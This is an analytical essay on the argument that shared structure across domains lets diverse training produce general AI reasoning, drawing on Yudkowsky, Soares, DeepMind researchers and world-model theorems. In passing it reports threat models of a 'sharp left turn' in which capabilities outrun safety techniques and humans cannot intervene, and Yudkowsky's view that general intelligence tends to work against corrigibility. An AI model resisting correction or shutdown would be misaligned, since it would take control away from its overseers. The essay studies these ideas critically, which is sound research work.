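# Shared Structure in the World as a Reason for General Problem-Solving to Emerge from Diverse Training

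## The argument and where it comes from

Large AI systems learn from mixed material such as computer code, chemistry, court rulings, chess games and gossip. Researchers disagree about whether the systems acquire a huge collection of separate tricks, each good for one kind of problem, or something closer to a single way of reasoning that works on all of those problems and on ones they weren't trained on. Several writers on AI risk expect the single way of reasoning, mainly because different parts of the world share the same structure. Logic is the same in chemistry as in contract law, and causes come before their effects in both. A learner that meets enough different problems therefore keeps running into the same regularities, and a procedure that uses them everywhere ought to require fewer resources and work better than a new trick for every problem.

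The argument is best known for a forecast that its proponents drew from it in 2022, that the abilities of AI systems will at some point spread quickly to subjects far from anything in their training.

### How a model is trained

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that encode the input, multiplies and adds them using its own stored numbers, called weights, and produces other numbers, which a program converts into a word, a chess move or whatever else the task requires. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random and which nobody sets by hand.

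Training sets them, and for that it needs a score. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a batch of examples. A language model, for instance, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word; its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/1024 costs 10. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

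$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Training consists of repeating this update on fresh batches of examples.

Reinforcement learning can train a model on tasks that come without correct answers to learn from. The model acts, for example by playing a game or writing a program, and a reward function scores the result. The update then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of language models commonly start with text prediction and add reinforcement learning afterwards.

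Loss and reward normally depend on outputs alone. Two networks that give identical outputs on every training example therefore get the same score, even if one has memorised the answers and the other calculates them.

The difference shows up on new examples. The training distribution is the range of examples that the training data are drawn from, and how often each kind occurs. Generalization is good performance on examples that were not in the training data, and it comes in degrees. A model trained on three-digit sums may get a new three-digit sum right but fail on ten-digit sums, which lie outside its training distribution. The argument here concerns the strongest form of generalization, where a model does well in a whole domain (a family of tasks with a common subject matter) that its training left out.

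A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but they can encode procedures as well as patterns. A fixed procedure can handle new inputs, just as a pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has typed into it before. *Deep Learning with Python*, in its chapter *Future of AI*, concludes from the fixed weights that the model is a static database, excellent at patterns close to its training examples and inherently poor at adapting. That would follow if weights could only hold patterns. The dispute is largely about whether a broadly trained model is better described as a database or as a procedure.

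### The argument as four premises

None of the authors who made the argument famous numbered its steps. A reconstruction from their texts looks like this:

1. Different domains share structure, meaning regularities that hold in many domains, so that learning them in one helps in another.
2. One process can exploit that structure across domains. It takes the details of a problem as input and otherwise proceeds in the same way each time.
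3. Training on many different tasks favours that process over a bundle of heuristics, which is a system whose broad ability is the sum of many rules that each work on a small range of cases.
4. The process then works in domains it was not trained on.

Addition is a small example of all four. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a network could in principle store the answer for each pair. It could instead store the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying. This shorter method covers every pair in the training data and also works for fifty-digit numbers, which the stored answers don't cover.

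Addition is a favorable case, though, because every sum has the same structure. Chemistry and contract law share only some structure, and the argument depends on that overlap being large enough to matter.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the world and the programs that could exist in it, not about training. Both could be true even if no AI system ever acquired the process, just as a theorem can have a short proof that no student finds. The argument depends most on premise 3, which brings in training. Premise 4 needs separate support, because a process that works in fifty training domains may depend on some feature that a new domain lacks.

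### Yudkowsky's list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in June 2022. The list explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the range of a human mind, to kill everyone. The argument about shared structure takes up only a few of its more than forty items.

Item 22 states premises 1 and 2 in one sentence. Yudkowsky writes that there is a "relatively simple core structure" that explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists "and not just a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions". He says the core relates to "low-entropy high-structure environments", and his evidence is that humans can walk on the Moon. Low entropy here means orderly. The world is far more predictable than a random jumble of the same parts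 would be, so a method for finding and using order can be applied almost anywhere.

Item 21 comes closest to an argument about training. Questions about what the environment is like, and how to find out, have something like a single right answer. When a model has a wrong belief, it makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent changes the weights. Gradient descent also corrects faults in how the model revises its beliefs, because these lead to bad predictions too. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". Since the corrections all come from one world, they all push towards the same answer.

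This is a decent reason to expect a trained model to be accurate, but a weaker reason to expect it to use a single process. If a model has a separate rule for each training task, and every rule gives correct answers on its task, there are no errors to correct. Getting from item 21 to premise 3 takes a further claim, either that separate rules use more resources than a shared process or that they fail more often when the examples are varied enough. Yudkowsky hints at this step when he says that the correction "can easily cohere with all the other predictive stuff", but he doesn't state it.

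Item 8 states the missing step: the best algorithms, and the ones that optimization finds most easily, readily carry over to problems that the AI's makers would prefer it not to solve. Its example is that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones, because any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones. This is true because colour has no bearing on driving. The example doesn't show that training in, say, programming and biology pushes a model towards a method that also works in diplomacy, which premise 3 requires.

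The comparison with arithmetic is in item 24, where Yudkowsky discusses corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. He thinks that general intelligence tends to work against corrigibility. Training it in, he suggests, would be like taking a system that has practised arithmetic until its machinery reflects "the common coherent core of arithmetic", and getting it to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. Training could perhaps teach the exception on a limited range of problems, but it would very probably fail on new problems far from that range. The comparison illustrates premise 3 but presupposes it, because the system in the example has already found the core.

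Yudkowsky explains in item 11 why he needs so much generalization. Some feats, such as building nanotechnology, are too expensive to practise through a million failures, so an AI that could do them would have to have learned the ability from other tasks. This makes premise 4 a condition for that kind of AI, but it doesn't show that anyone will meet the condition.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

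Nate Soares, who then led the same institute, named the forecast the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*, also from 2022. He describes it as the point at which AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training environments. He imagines one system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Soares says an AI that rewrites its own code in a loop is one possible route to the turn but not a necessary one, though readers have sometimes taken the forecast to be about such a loop.

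Shared structure is Soares's reason for expecting the turn. He writes that many different training scenarios teach an AI "the same instrumental lessons" about how to think accurately and usefully, meaning lessons that help with almost any aim. A simple logical structure underlies these lessons. He too illustrates this with arithmetic, where a few laws account for what happens when four people pool their bags of apples and then divide the contents between two. Good capabilities therefore form "something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. If this is right, the choice of training tasks matters less than one would think, provided that training pushes the system far enough. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, July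 2022) uses the image again, describing the turn as the point when a system slides into the well.

Soares applies this reasoning to abilities, not goals. He says that the pull toward general problem-solving does not determine what a system optimizes for, and that no equally strong pull draws it toward the objectives its developers would prefer.

He says he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it" when he describes the turn, and he allows that the post may not convince readers. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn. But he can't say in advance which thresholds, which limits their use as a test of the forecast. The premises are easier to test, since one can train small networks on few tasks or on many and look at what they learn.

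### A version with the parts separated

In August 2022 four researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried to make the forecast more precise. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided it into three claims:

- Capabilities will generalize far, into domains that training did not optimize for and with no tuning for them.
- Techniques for keeping AI systems safe that worked earlier will fail during this transition.
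- Humans will be unable to step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't fix the problem.

The claim about capabilities came with two optional additions: that abilities in different domains will generalize at the same time, and that the change will come as a jump. One can therefore accept that capabilities will generalize far but reject the idea that they will do so suddenly. Only the claim about capabilities rests on the argument from shared structure.

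They support it by citing Yudkowsky's core of general intelligence, which they describe as a most effective way of updating beliefs and selecting actions. Of the mechanisms they then list, the most important here starts with a model that relies on domain-specific heuristics. Optimization finds a general meta-learning algorithm, which replaces the heuristics and greatly speeds up learning. In meta-learning, or learning how to learn, training produces a procedure in the weights that can learn from whatever the input contains, without further changes to the weights. Such a model would work out a rule for a new domain when it encountered one, without needing a stored rule.

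Krakovna and colleagues offer this as one way the turn could happen and don't estimate how likely it is. Some of their other mechanisms don't involve a switch from heuristics to a general process. Developers might give a model a memory that grows until its knowledge passes some critical point, or the model might write notes to itself and improve faster than it could through training. A model with a large enough collection of heuristics and good notes might manage some of this. Far generalization could therefore occur even if premise 3 is false, and evidence of it wouldn't by itself show that a single process was responsible.

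### What the authors argue for and what they assert

Premise 1, that domains share structure, gets hardly any defence in these texts. Yudkowsky illustrates it with orderly environments and Soares with apples, and both seem to regard it as obvious. It may be obvious in the weak sense that physics applies everywhere, but that leaves open how much this shared structure would help with work such as contract law.

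Thane Ruthenis, who shares their outlook but says he doesn't speak for them, gave a fuller defence in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He starts from the fact that any agent lives in a world too big for it to represent in full. It has to rely on summaries, which work because the world is full of regularities. But each level of description has its own rules. A ball doesn't behave like the particles in it, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with those of grammar. An agent can't know in advance what the next level will be like, so it needs to be able to model anything. Ruthenis concludes that agents are forced to reason generally by the world they live in, much as anyone who wants to draw sound conclusions from incomplete information is forced to follow the rules of probability.

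The comparison with probability is the best part of the argument, and it also shows the argument's limits. A small set of reasonable requirements fixes the rules of probability, which determine which degrees of belief are consistent with each other. But a thousand separate heuristics could each follow those rules in their own domain, so the rules don't determine what kind of mechanism produces the beliefs.

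The main evidence for premise 2, that one process can exploit the structure, is that humans reached the Moon with brains that evolved for other work. The same example also has to support premise 4. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with his posts, makes the point most plainly in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), where he writes that humans got all the sciences at once, with no evolutionary fine-tuning for any of them. His companion piece, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), concedes that the kind of general intelligence he means has no formal definition. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes this too and calls it unsatisfying. Without a definition, it's hard to say what would count as finding the process inside a network.

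Premise 3 is that varied training favours the single process. Yudkowsky argues for part of it, the pressure towards accuracy, and asserts the rest. Soares asserts the premise without arguing for it, using the image of an attractor well. Bensinger grants that a narrow system could probably master one hard science, or open-heart surgery, without the machinery for reasoning about all the sciences, but he expects people to find the general kind first, as evolution did.

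Readers with relevant expertise disagree about the items that contain the argument. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Krakovna, 2022) collects the views of eight team members, who spoke for themselves and not for the company. Item 8, the one with the red and blue cars, was among those they agreed with most, while items 21 and 22 were among the most controversial. But items 21 and 22 also contain claims about goals, and in the published comments on item 22, respondents objected to those claims. One thought that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment too. None disputed that intelligence has a simple core. Another item contains the related idea that abilities in different domains rise together. One respondent mostly agreed with it and called it "my guess about the nature of intelligence", which also seems a fair description of premise 3.

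Ruthenis argues that the general process exists but doesn't believe that the language models of 2023 had it. He calls his theoretical reasons for this strong, yet some of the models' outputs make him "nervously double-check" his assumptions, and he thinks the question is very hard to settle from the outside. In his example, a prompt sets a nonsense word, "vulpnftj", equal to −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, and models answer 2. He explains this with a tree of ready-made modules, in which the bottom one slots in the name of a variable, the one above it solves equations, and a higher one handles mathematical reasoning in general. Similar trees cover philosophy and physics. On his account, the model fills in the blanks and never builds a new module. If he was right about those models, training on nearly every subject that people write about had produced a very large bundle of heuristics rather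 than the general process.

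## What it means for domains to share structure

Ruthenis believed in 2023 that training on nearly every subject had produced only a bundle of heuristics. If so, one possible reason is that the subjects have too little in common, which would contradict Premise 1. The "shared structure" in that premise can mean several things, and some of them would help a learner much more than others.

### Logic, causes and physics

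Rules of inference hold in every domain. If all contracts signed under threat are void, and this contract was signed under threat, then it is void. A chemist can use the same pattern to conclude that a piece of metal conducts electricity, because all metals do.

The rules of probability are just as general. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes out positive for 9% of healthy people. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a patient with a positive test is ill:

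$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.09}\approx 0.09$$

A bank that screens signatures for forgeries could use the same formula. But the formula doesn't supply the 1%, the 90% or the 9%, and a learner can't work out how common forgeries are from what it knows about the disease.

Causal organization is another thing that domains might share. The standard account is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out for machine learning. They treat the probability of everything that happens in a system as a product of separate mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes:

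$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes ("parents") of the variable Xᵢ. For example, rain affects the harvest, and the harvest affects the price of bread. If a government sets the price by decree, it replaces the pricing mechanism, but rain still affects the harvest as before. Schölkopf and colleagues expect most small changes in the world to alter only a few mechanisms. A learner that represents the mechanisms separately then has to relearn only the ones that changed.

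This helps a learner whose circumstances change, but it's weaker support for transfer between domains than it seems, because the principle also requires that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. Schölkopf and colleagues express this in terms of compression. If each mechanism is written as a string of bits, compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. So knowing how rain affects harvests doesn't help a learner work out how harvests affect prices, and there's even less reason to expect it to help with chemistry. Causal systems in different domains do share a format, in which variables have direct causes and one mechanism can be changed without disturbing the rest. A method for discovering causes by experiment could use that format in any domain, but it would still have to discover the causes in each one.

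The stability of mechanisms also has exceptions. A switch controls a lamp only while the power is on, so the causal rule itself will seem to change to a learner that can't see whether the power is on. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) handles such cases by giving the learner several causal graphs, each triggered by a hidden condition. There is still a regularity to learn, but it is harder to find.

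Some regularities come from physics. Things directly affect only what is near them (locality), the same laws hold in different places and at different times (a kind of symmetry), and objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. These regularities are useful to a robot in a kitchen or a laboratory, but locality doesn't help with interpreting a contract.

### Form and content in chess and Go

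Two domains can share a lot of structure and still differ. In both chess and Go, for example, it helps to look ahead by considering a move, then the opponent's best reply, then the best answer to that. A programmer can write this procedure once and run it on either game by supplying the rules and a way to judge positions.

Chess and Go differ in how players judge positions. A chess player needs to know that a queen is worth more than a rook and that an exposed king is in danger, while a Go player needs to know that a group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces. This knowledge doesn't transfer from either game to the other.

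Looking further ahead can't replace knowledge of the particular game, because the number of possible continuations grows too quickly. With 30 legal moves in each chess position, six moves can unfold in about 730 million ways, and with 200 legal moves in each Go position, in 64 trillion. The player has to stop looking at some point and judge the position. The same procedure fits both games, but the facts it needs are mostly different for each, and the procedure is of limited use without them.

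Yudkowsky and Soares need mainly shared form. Nobody expects an AI to find facts about chemistry in a contract.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

A learner needs regularity of some kind. David Wolpert proved this for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a companion result for search. These are called the no-free-lunch theorems.

A tiny case shows how the theorem about learning works. Suppose a task has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is also 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A learner sees six of the inputs with their labels. The inputs 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the label 0, and 100 and 101 have the label 1. It looks as if the label copies the first digit, in which case 110 and 111 should both get a 1. But four of the 256 labelings agree with the six examples:

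| Label of 110 | Label of 111 | Correct predictions by a learner that copies the first digit | Correct predictions by a learner that reverses the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If all four are equally likely, both learners average one correct prediction out of two, the same as flipping a coin. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) generalizes this to |Y| possible labels. When every labeling is equally likely, any algorithm has an expected error rate of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on the unseen inputs, whatever its training data, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that every situation in which a learner does well has an "inverse" situation in which it does badly, so its average performance over all situations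 equals random guessing.

The theorem about search applies, for instance, to someone looking for the highest point in a landscape who can measure only one height at a time. If every assignment of heights is equally likely, walking uphill finds high ground no faster on average than walking downhill. Both theorems exclude cases the algorithm has already seen. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that counting them would reward an algorithm for repeating its training data or returning to a good point it had already found, which people rarely want to measure.

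The no free lunch theorem treats all labelings as equally likely, an assumption that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) rejects as absurd for any real situation. Almost all labelings look like random noise, and neither humans nor algorithms could learn anything in a world made of them. According to Lattimore and Hutter, people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should focus on specific domains. This reasoning would rule out the argument from shared structure, but it would also rule out heuristics, which rely on new cases resembling old ones too.

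The theorems do show that the argument requires the world to be unusually regular compared with other conceivable worlds. It is less clear how specific a learner's assumptions about that regularity must be. The *Treatise* cites Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation and favours the shorter ones, as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, whatever its type. No computer can fully carry out this method. For practical algorithms, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the narrower claim that one can justify a learning method relative to a chosen class of rules, but can't justify the class absolutely. A general reasoning process would therefore generalize across domains with the kinds of order it can detect, and premise 1 has to be a claim about the actual world.

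### How regular the actual world is

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attribute the success of neural networks partly to physics. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible yes-or-no functions of n binary variables, so describing an arbitrary one takes at least 2ⁿ bits. For n above 260, that exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 variables, and networks handle much larger pictures. The functions that people want networks to compute must therefore be a tiny and special subset of the possible ones.

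Lin and colleagues name four properties that make the functions of practical interest special: symmetry, locality, compositionality and polynomial log-probability. A black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels shows how much such properties can simplify learning. A full table of how probable each possible picture is would have about 10⁸⁷ entries. If the logarithm of the probability is a polynomial whose terms involve at most two pixels each, 41,906 numbers are enough. If only neighbouring pixels interact (locality), 834 are enough. If the terms are also the same everywhere and in both directions (symmetry), the number falls to three. Real pictures aren't nearly so simple, but each property removes most of what the learner would otherwise have to find out.

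Compositionality means that complicated things are built from simpler ones in stages, which favours networks with many layers. For example, Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n variables, or about a million for 20 variables. A deeper network can multiply the variables in pairs, then multiply the products, and so on.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) raises an objection that seems right but incomplete. The simple polynomials in the physics argument describe the functions physicists care about, but an image classifier has to recognize dogs from pixels, which requires regularities at the scale of dogs. Physics allows such regularities but doesn't specify what they are, and contract law is even further from anything a physicist would write down.

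In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) base their reply on how compressible data are, rather than on physics. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Few strings can be compressed much, because short programs are scarce. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum and colleagues argue that in practice, however, highly complex data are extremely uncommon. They also argue that real learning problems share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks have the right inductive biases for it, meaning tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

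Compressibility within each domain answers the no-free-lunch theorems and explains why learning works at all, but every domain could still need its own methods. Premise 1 also requires structure that domains share. A dictionary and a table of logarithms are both highly compressible, but working out the pattern in the logarithms doesn't help anyone learn the words. Showing that two domains share structure requires showing that their data take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately.

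### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve some objective. They assumed that the agent already does well when its environment changes, and worked out what it must have learned.

The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. To keep the problem manageable, the setup assumes that the decision doesn't influence the environment, just as a forecast doesn't influence the weather. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how likely the various states of the environment are, since otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing about them. Interventions then change the environment.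 They can set a variable to some value, alter it by a rule that ignores the other variables, or apply one of several such changes at random. The agent learns what the change is but gets no practice with it.

If the agent decides optimally under all such changes, the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility can be recovered from its decisions alone. The theorem holds for all environments except a vanishingly small set of finely balanced ones. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the same variables.

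The proof infers probabilities from the point at which an optimal agent's decision changes. For example, a doctor might score 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the unknown probability that exposure to a toxin leaves a patient sick. An observer tells the doctor that a patient was exposed, and that with probability 1 − q someone also gave the patient a perfect antidote. The patient is then sick with probability qp, so the doctor should treat when qp is above one half, or equivalently when q is above 1/(2p). If an optimal doctor starts treating at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. If the doctor starts treating unexposed patients at q = 0.83, their probability of being sick without the antidote is about 0.6. The observer can conclude, without examining any patients, that the toxin causes illness, raising its probability from about 0.6 to 0.8. Richens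 and Everitt tested a procedure of this kind on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Data on how often two variables occur together generally don't reveal which one causes the other. If the training data don't contain that information in some form, no amount of training on them will make the agent robust to all these changes.

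### What a general agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for changes of goal. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses of "world model" that range from predictors of how a system will change to models that generate future observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly, for an estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and possible s′.

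This time the agent's actions do affect the environment, which has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent succeeds at every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

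$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001, so longer plans require a more accurate model.

The proof uses either-or goals to infer probabilities from an agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 on each try. The robot must either press a red button and then open the door at most k times in ten tries, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. An optimal robot therefore presses blue for k = 2 and red for k = 3, and from that switch we can infer that the door opens about three times in ten.

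The result fails for an agent whose goals all concern the very next step, because such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. The result seems fairly robust for longer goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely on some goals, as long as they did well on average. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of the environment, and showed that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough. But Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, because an agent to which everything looks the same can satisfy such goals perfectly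 while knowing nothing about the world.

The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes only that an agent has mastered n simple goals in an environment. Such an agent has enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal there. This is about as close as anyone has come to a theorem that diverse training yields general ability. They see a possible link between their result and the sudden breadth of large models.

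### One environment at a time

This still falls some way short of premise 1. The theorems concern a single environment, and a world model for one environment isn't a reasoning process for all of them. Treating chess, chemistry and contract law as regions of one huge environment doesn't solve the problem. The theorem would then imply that a competent agent has a model of all three, but the proof recovers the transition probabilities one by one, so three models with nothing in common would satisfy the theorem.

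The theorems also apply to any mechanism. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every situation and goal would count as containing a world model. This is a serious limitation for settling whether an agent has a reusable process or a bundle of heuristics, because a good enough bundle would also count.

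It may also be unrealistic to expect competence across a whole environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% as goals get deeper, because small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 100 steps does only about 37% as well as possible overall. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They expect general agents to model some transitions accurately, such as the login step that many web tasks depend on, and possibly to have quite wrong models of transitions their plans never use.

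The 2024 theorem supports premise 1 a little more, because in it the same causal model serves many altered versions of an environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how a planner might use this when the current version is uncertain. The planner tracks the probable states and the probable versions together, and uses both to plan. This is one procedure working in many settings, as premise 2 requires, but the settings are variations on a causal model that the planner already has. They could include a hospital ward before and after it adopts a new treatment, but not domains as different as chemistry and contract law.

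### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed a reason to expect more overlap than this. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth suggests that for most systems, only a small summary of what goes on inside matters to anything far away. A container of gas holds a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks that most high-level human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones. In slides for a talk, Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

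If the hypothesis is right, it explains why two AI systems with different designs might form similar concepts of the same things. But premise 1 requires different things to share structure. Every mind might form the concepts "acid" and "contract" even if the two concepts had nothing to do with each other.

A reader's comment under Wentworth's post disputes even that learners agree with each other, arguing that languages, cultures and academic fields categorize the world differently although the people in them have nearly identical brains. The comment targets the strong form of the hypothesis, and a weaker form could allow some minor variation. The academic fields are the most relevant example for premise 1, since they suggest that which summaries are useful depends on what one is trying to do.

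### How much of a domain is shared

One objection is that logic, causality and physics hold everywhere but make up only a small part of what each domain demands. A brilliant logician who has never studied law can't say whether a contract needs a witness. The theorems about world models strengthen this objection, because a capable agent must mostly encode specific facts about how likely a given action is to have a given effect in a given situation. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder.

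The best reply is that domains also share ways of acquiring content. In both chemistry and law, it helps to change one thing at a time, look for cases that would prove an idea wrong, and trust a source less after it has made mistakes. A learner with these habits can start with few facts about a new domain and learn the rest. This is probably the most defensible version of premise 1, and it's the closest to the "instrumental lessons" that Soares has in mind.

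Even so, these habits take time to produce results. A chemist has to wait for the reaction, and a lawyer has to read the statutes. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that agents in domains too complex or unpredictable to model in advance will have to learn on the job, and can learn only as fast as the world responds.

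## A reusable reasoning process and a bundle of heuristics told apart

Premise 2 is that the habits of inquiry that chemistry and law share could all be steps in a single procedure. A useful definition of "single procedure" has to exclude a drawer full of recipe cards with the rule "find the card that fits the problem and follow it". Otherwise the premise is trivially true, because one can describe any system as a single process.

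One way to do that is to write down where the answer comes from. A system with a reusable reasoning process answers a problem x from domain d by calculating

$$P(x, k_d)$$

where P is the same procedure in every domain and k_d is what the system knows about this one, such as the rules of chess or the boiling points of solvents. P has to work the answer out from that knowledge. A bundle of heuristics instead applies r_j(x), where r_j is whichever rule covers the case. Outside the range of all its rules, the system does no better than guessing. With the recipe cards, someone did the working out when they wrote each card.

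Most real systems probably contain some of both, so it's more useful to find out how much of a system's ability comes from each.

### Four tests

The growth test measures how large a system has to be as it handles more tasks. Suppose a bundle of heuristics needs 1,000 bits of rules for each task, while a reusable process needs 40,000 bits plus 200 bits of facts per task. Both need 50,000 bits for 50 tasks, but for 500 tasks the bundle needs 500,000 bits and the process only 140,000. Both keep growing, so growth alone doesn't indicate a bundle, and the test has to compare how much each further task adds. If a domain consists almost entirely of particular facts, the process saves very little.

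The combination test gives the system familiar elements in an arrangement that was missing from its training. Yudkowsky suggested an example in September 2021, in a written conversation about shallow understanding with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a future model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but he conceded that Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, had already shown the two abilities to be very close together. It is also hard to know what was missing from the training data, since someone on the internet has probably asked about a rectangle of nearly every size.

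The shared-parts test requires examining a system's internal parts. If disabling one part makes the system worse at planning in chess, chemistry and law, all three domains use that part. This is evidence of a reusable reasoning process only if the part does some of the reasoning. A language model needs to recognize words in every domain, so damaging its word recognition would make it worse in all of them, even if the rest of the model were only a bundle of heuristics.

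The failure test distinguishes the two by their pattern of mistakes. A heuristic works up to the edge of its range and then fails abruptly, while a general procedure gets gradually worse as problems become longer or harder and it runs short of time or memory. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky proposed a version of this test that involves showing the system an example slightly outside its data and watching it fail, and Ngo roughly agreed.

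But the failure test can mislead in both directions. A pocket calculator adds by a general procedure and still fails suddenly when the result no longer fits on the display. Ngo described an agent that reasons in general and powerful ways for a few days but then forgets what it is doing, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. It also fails suddenly, though it lacks only one skill. The performance of a bundle with thousands of overlapping rules could decline smoothly, since only a few more rules would stop applying with each step away from the training data.

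### Systems that are hard to classify

| System | Growth with more tasks | New combinations | Parts that several domains share | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One entry per case | None | Only the step that finds the entry | Abrupt |
| Chess engine | New knowledge for every new game | Good within chess | None, since it has one domain | Gradual with less time, total outside chess |
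| Router with a thousand specialists | One specialist per task | Depends on the router | The router | At the edge of each specialist |
| General learner that stores heuristics | New rules for every task | Slow at first, then good | The learning process | Abrupt at first, then recovers with practice |

The lookup table is easy to classify in practice because it gets too big. If a situation has 20 yes-or-no features, a table needs 1,048,576 entries, and ten more features raise that to over a billion. In principle, a large enough table could answer every question correctly, so we would have to identify it by its size rather than by its answers.

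In a chess engine, the look-ahead search is P and the learned evaluation of positions is part of k. The search is a reasoning process within chess because it contributes in every position. In 2017, DeepMind used the same program, AlphaZero, to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each. This is good evidence for premise 2 within board games, but it isn't evidence that training produces the process, because people wrote the search.

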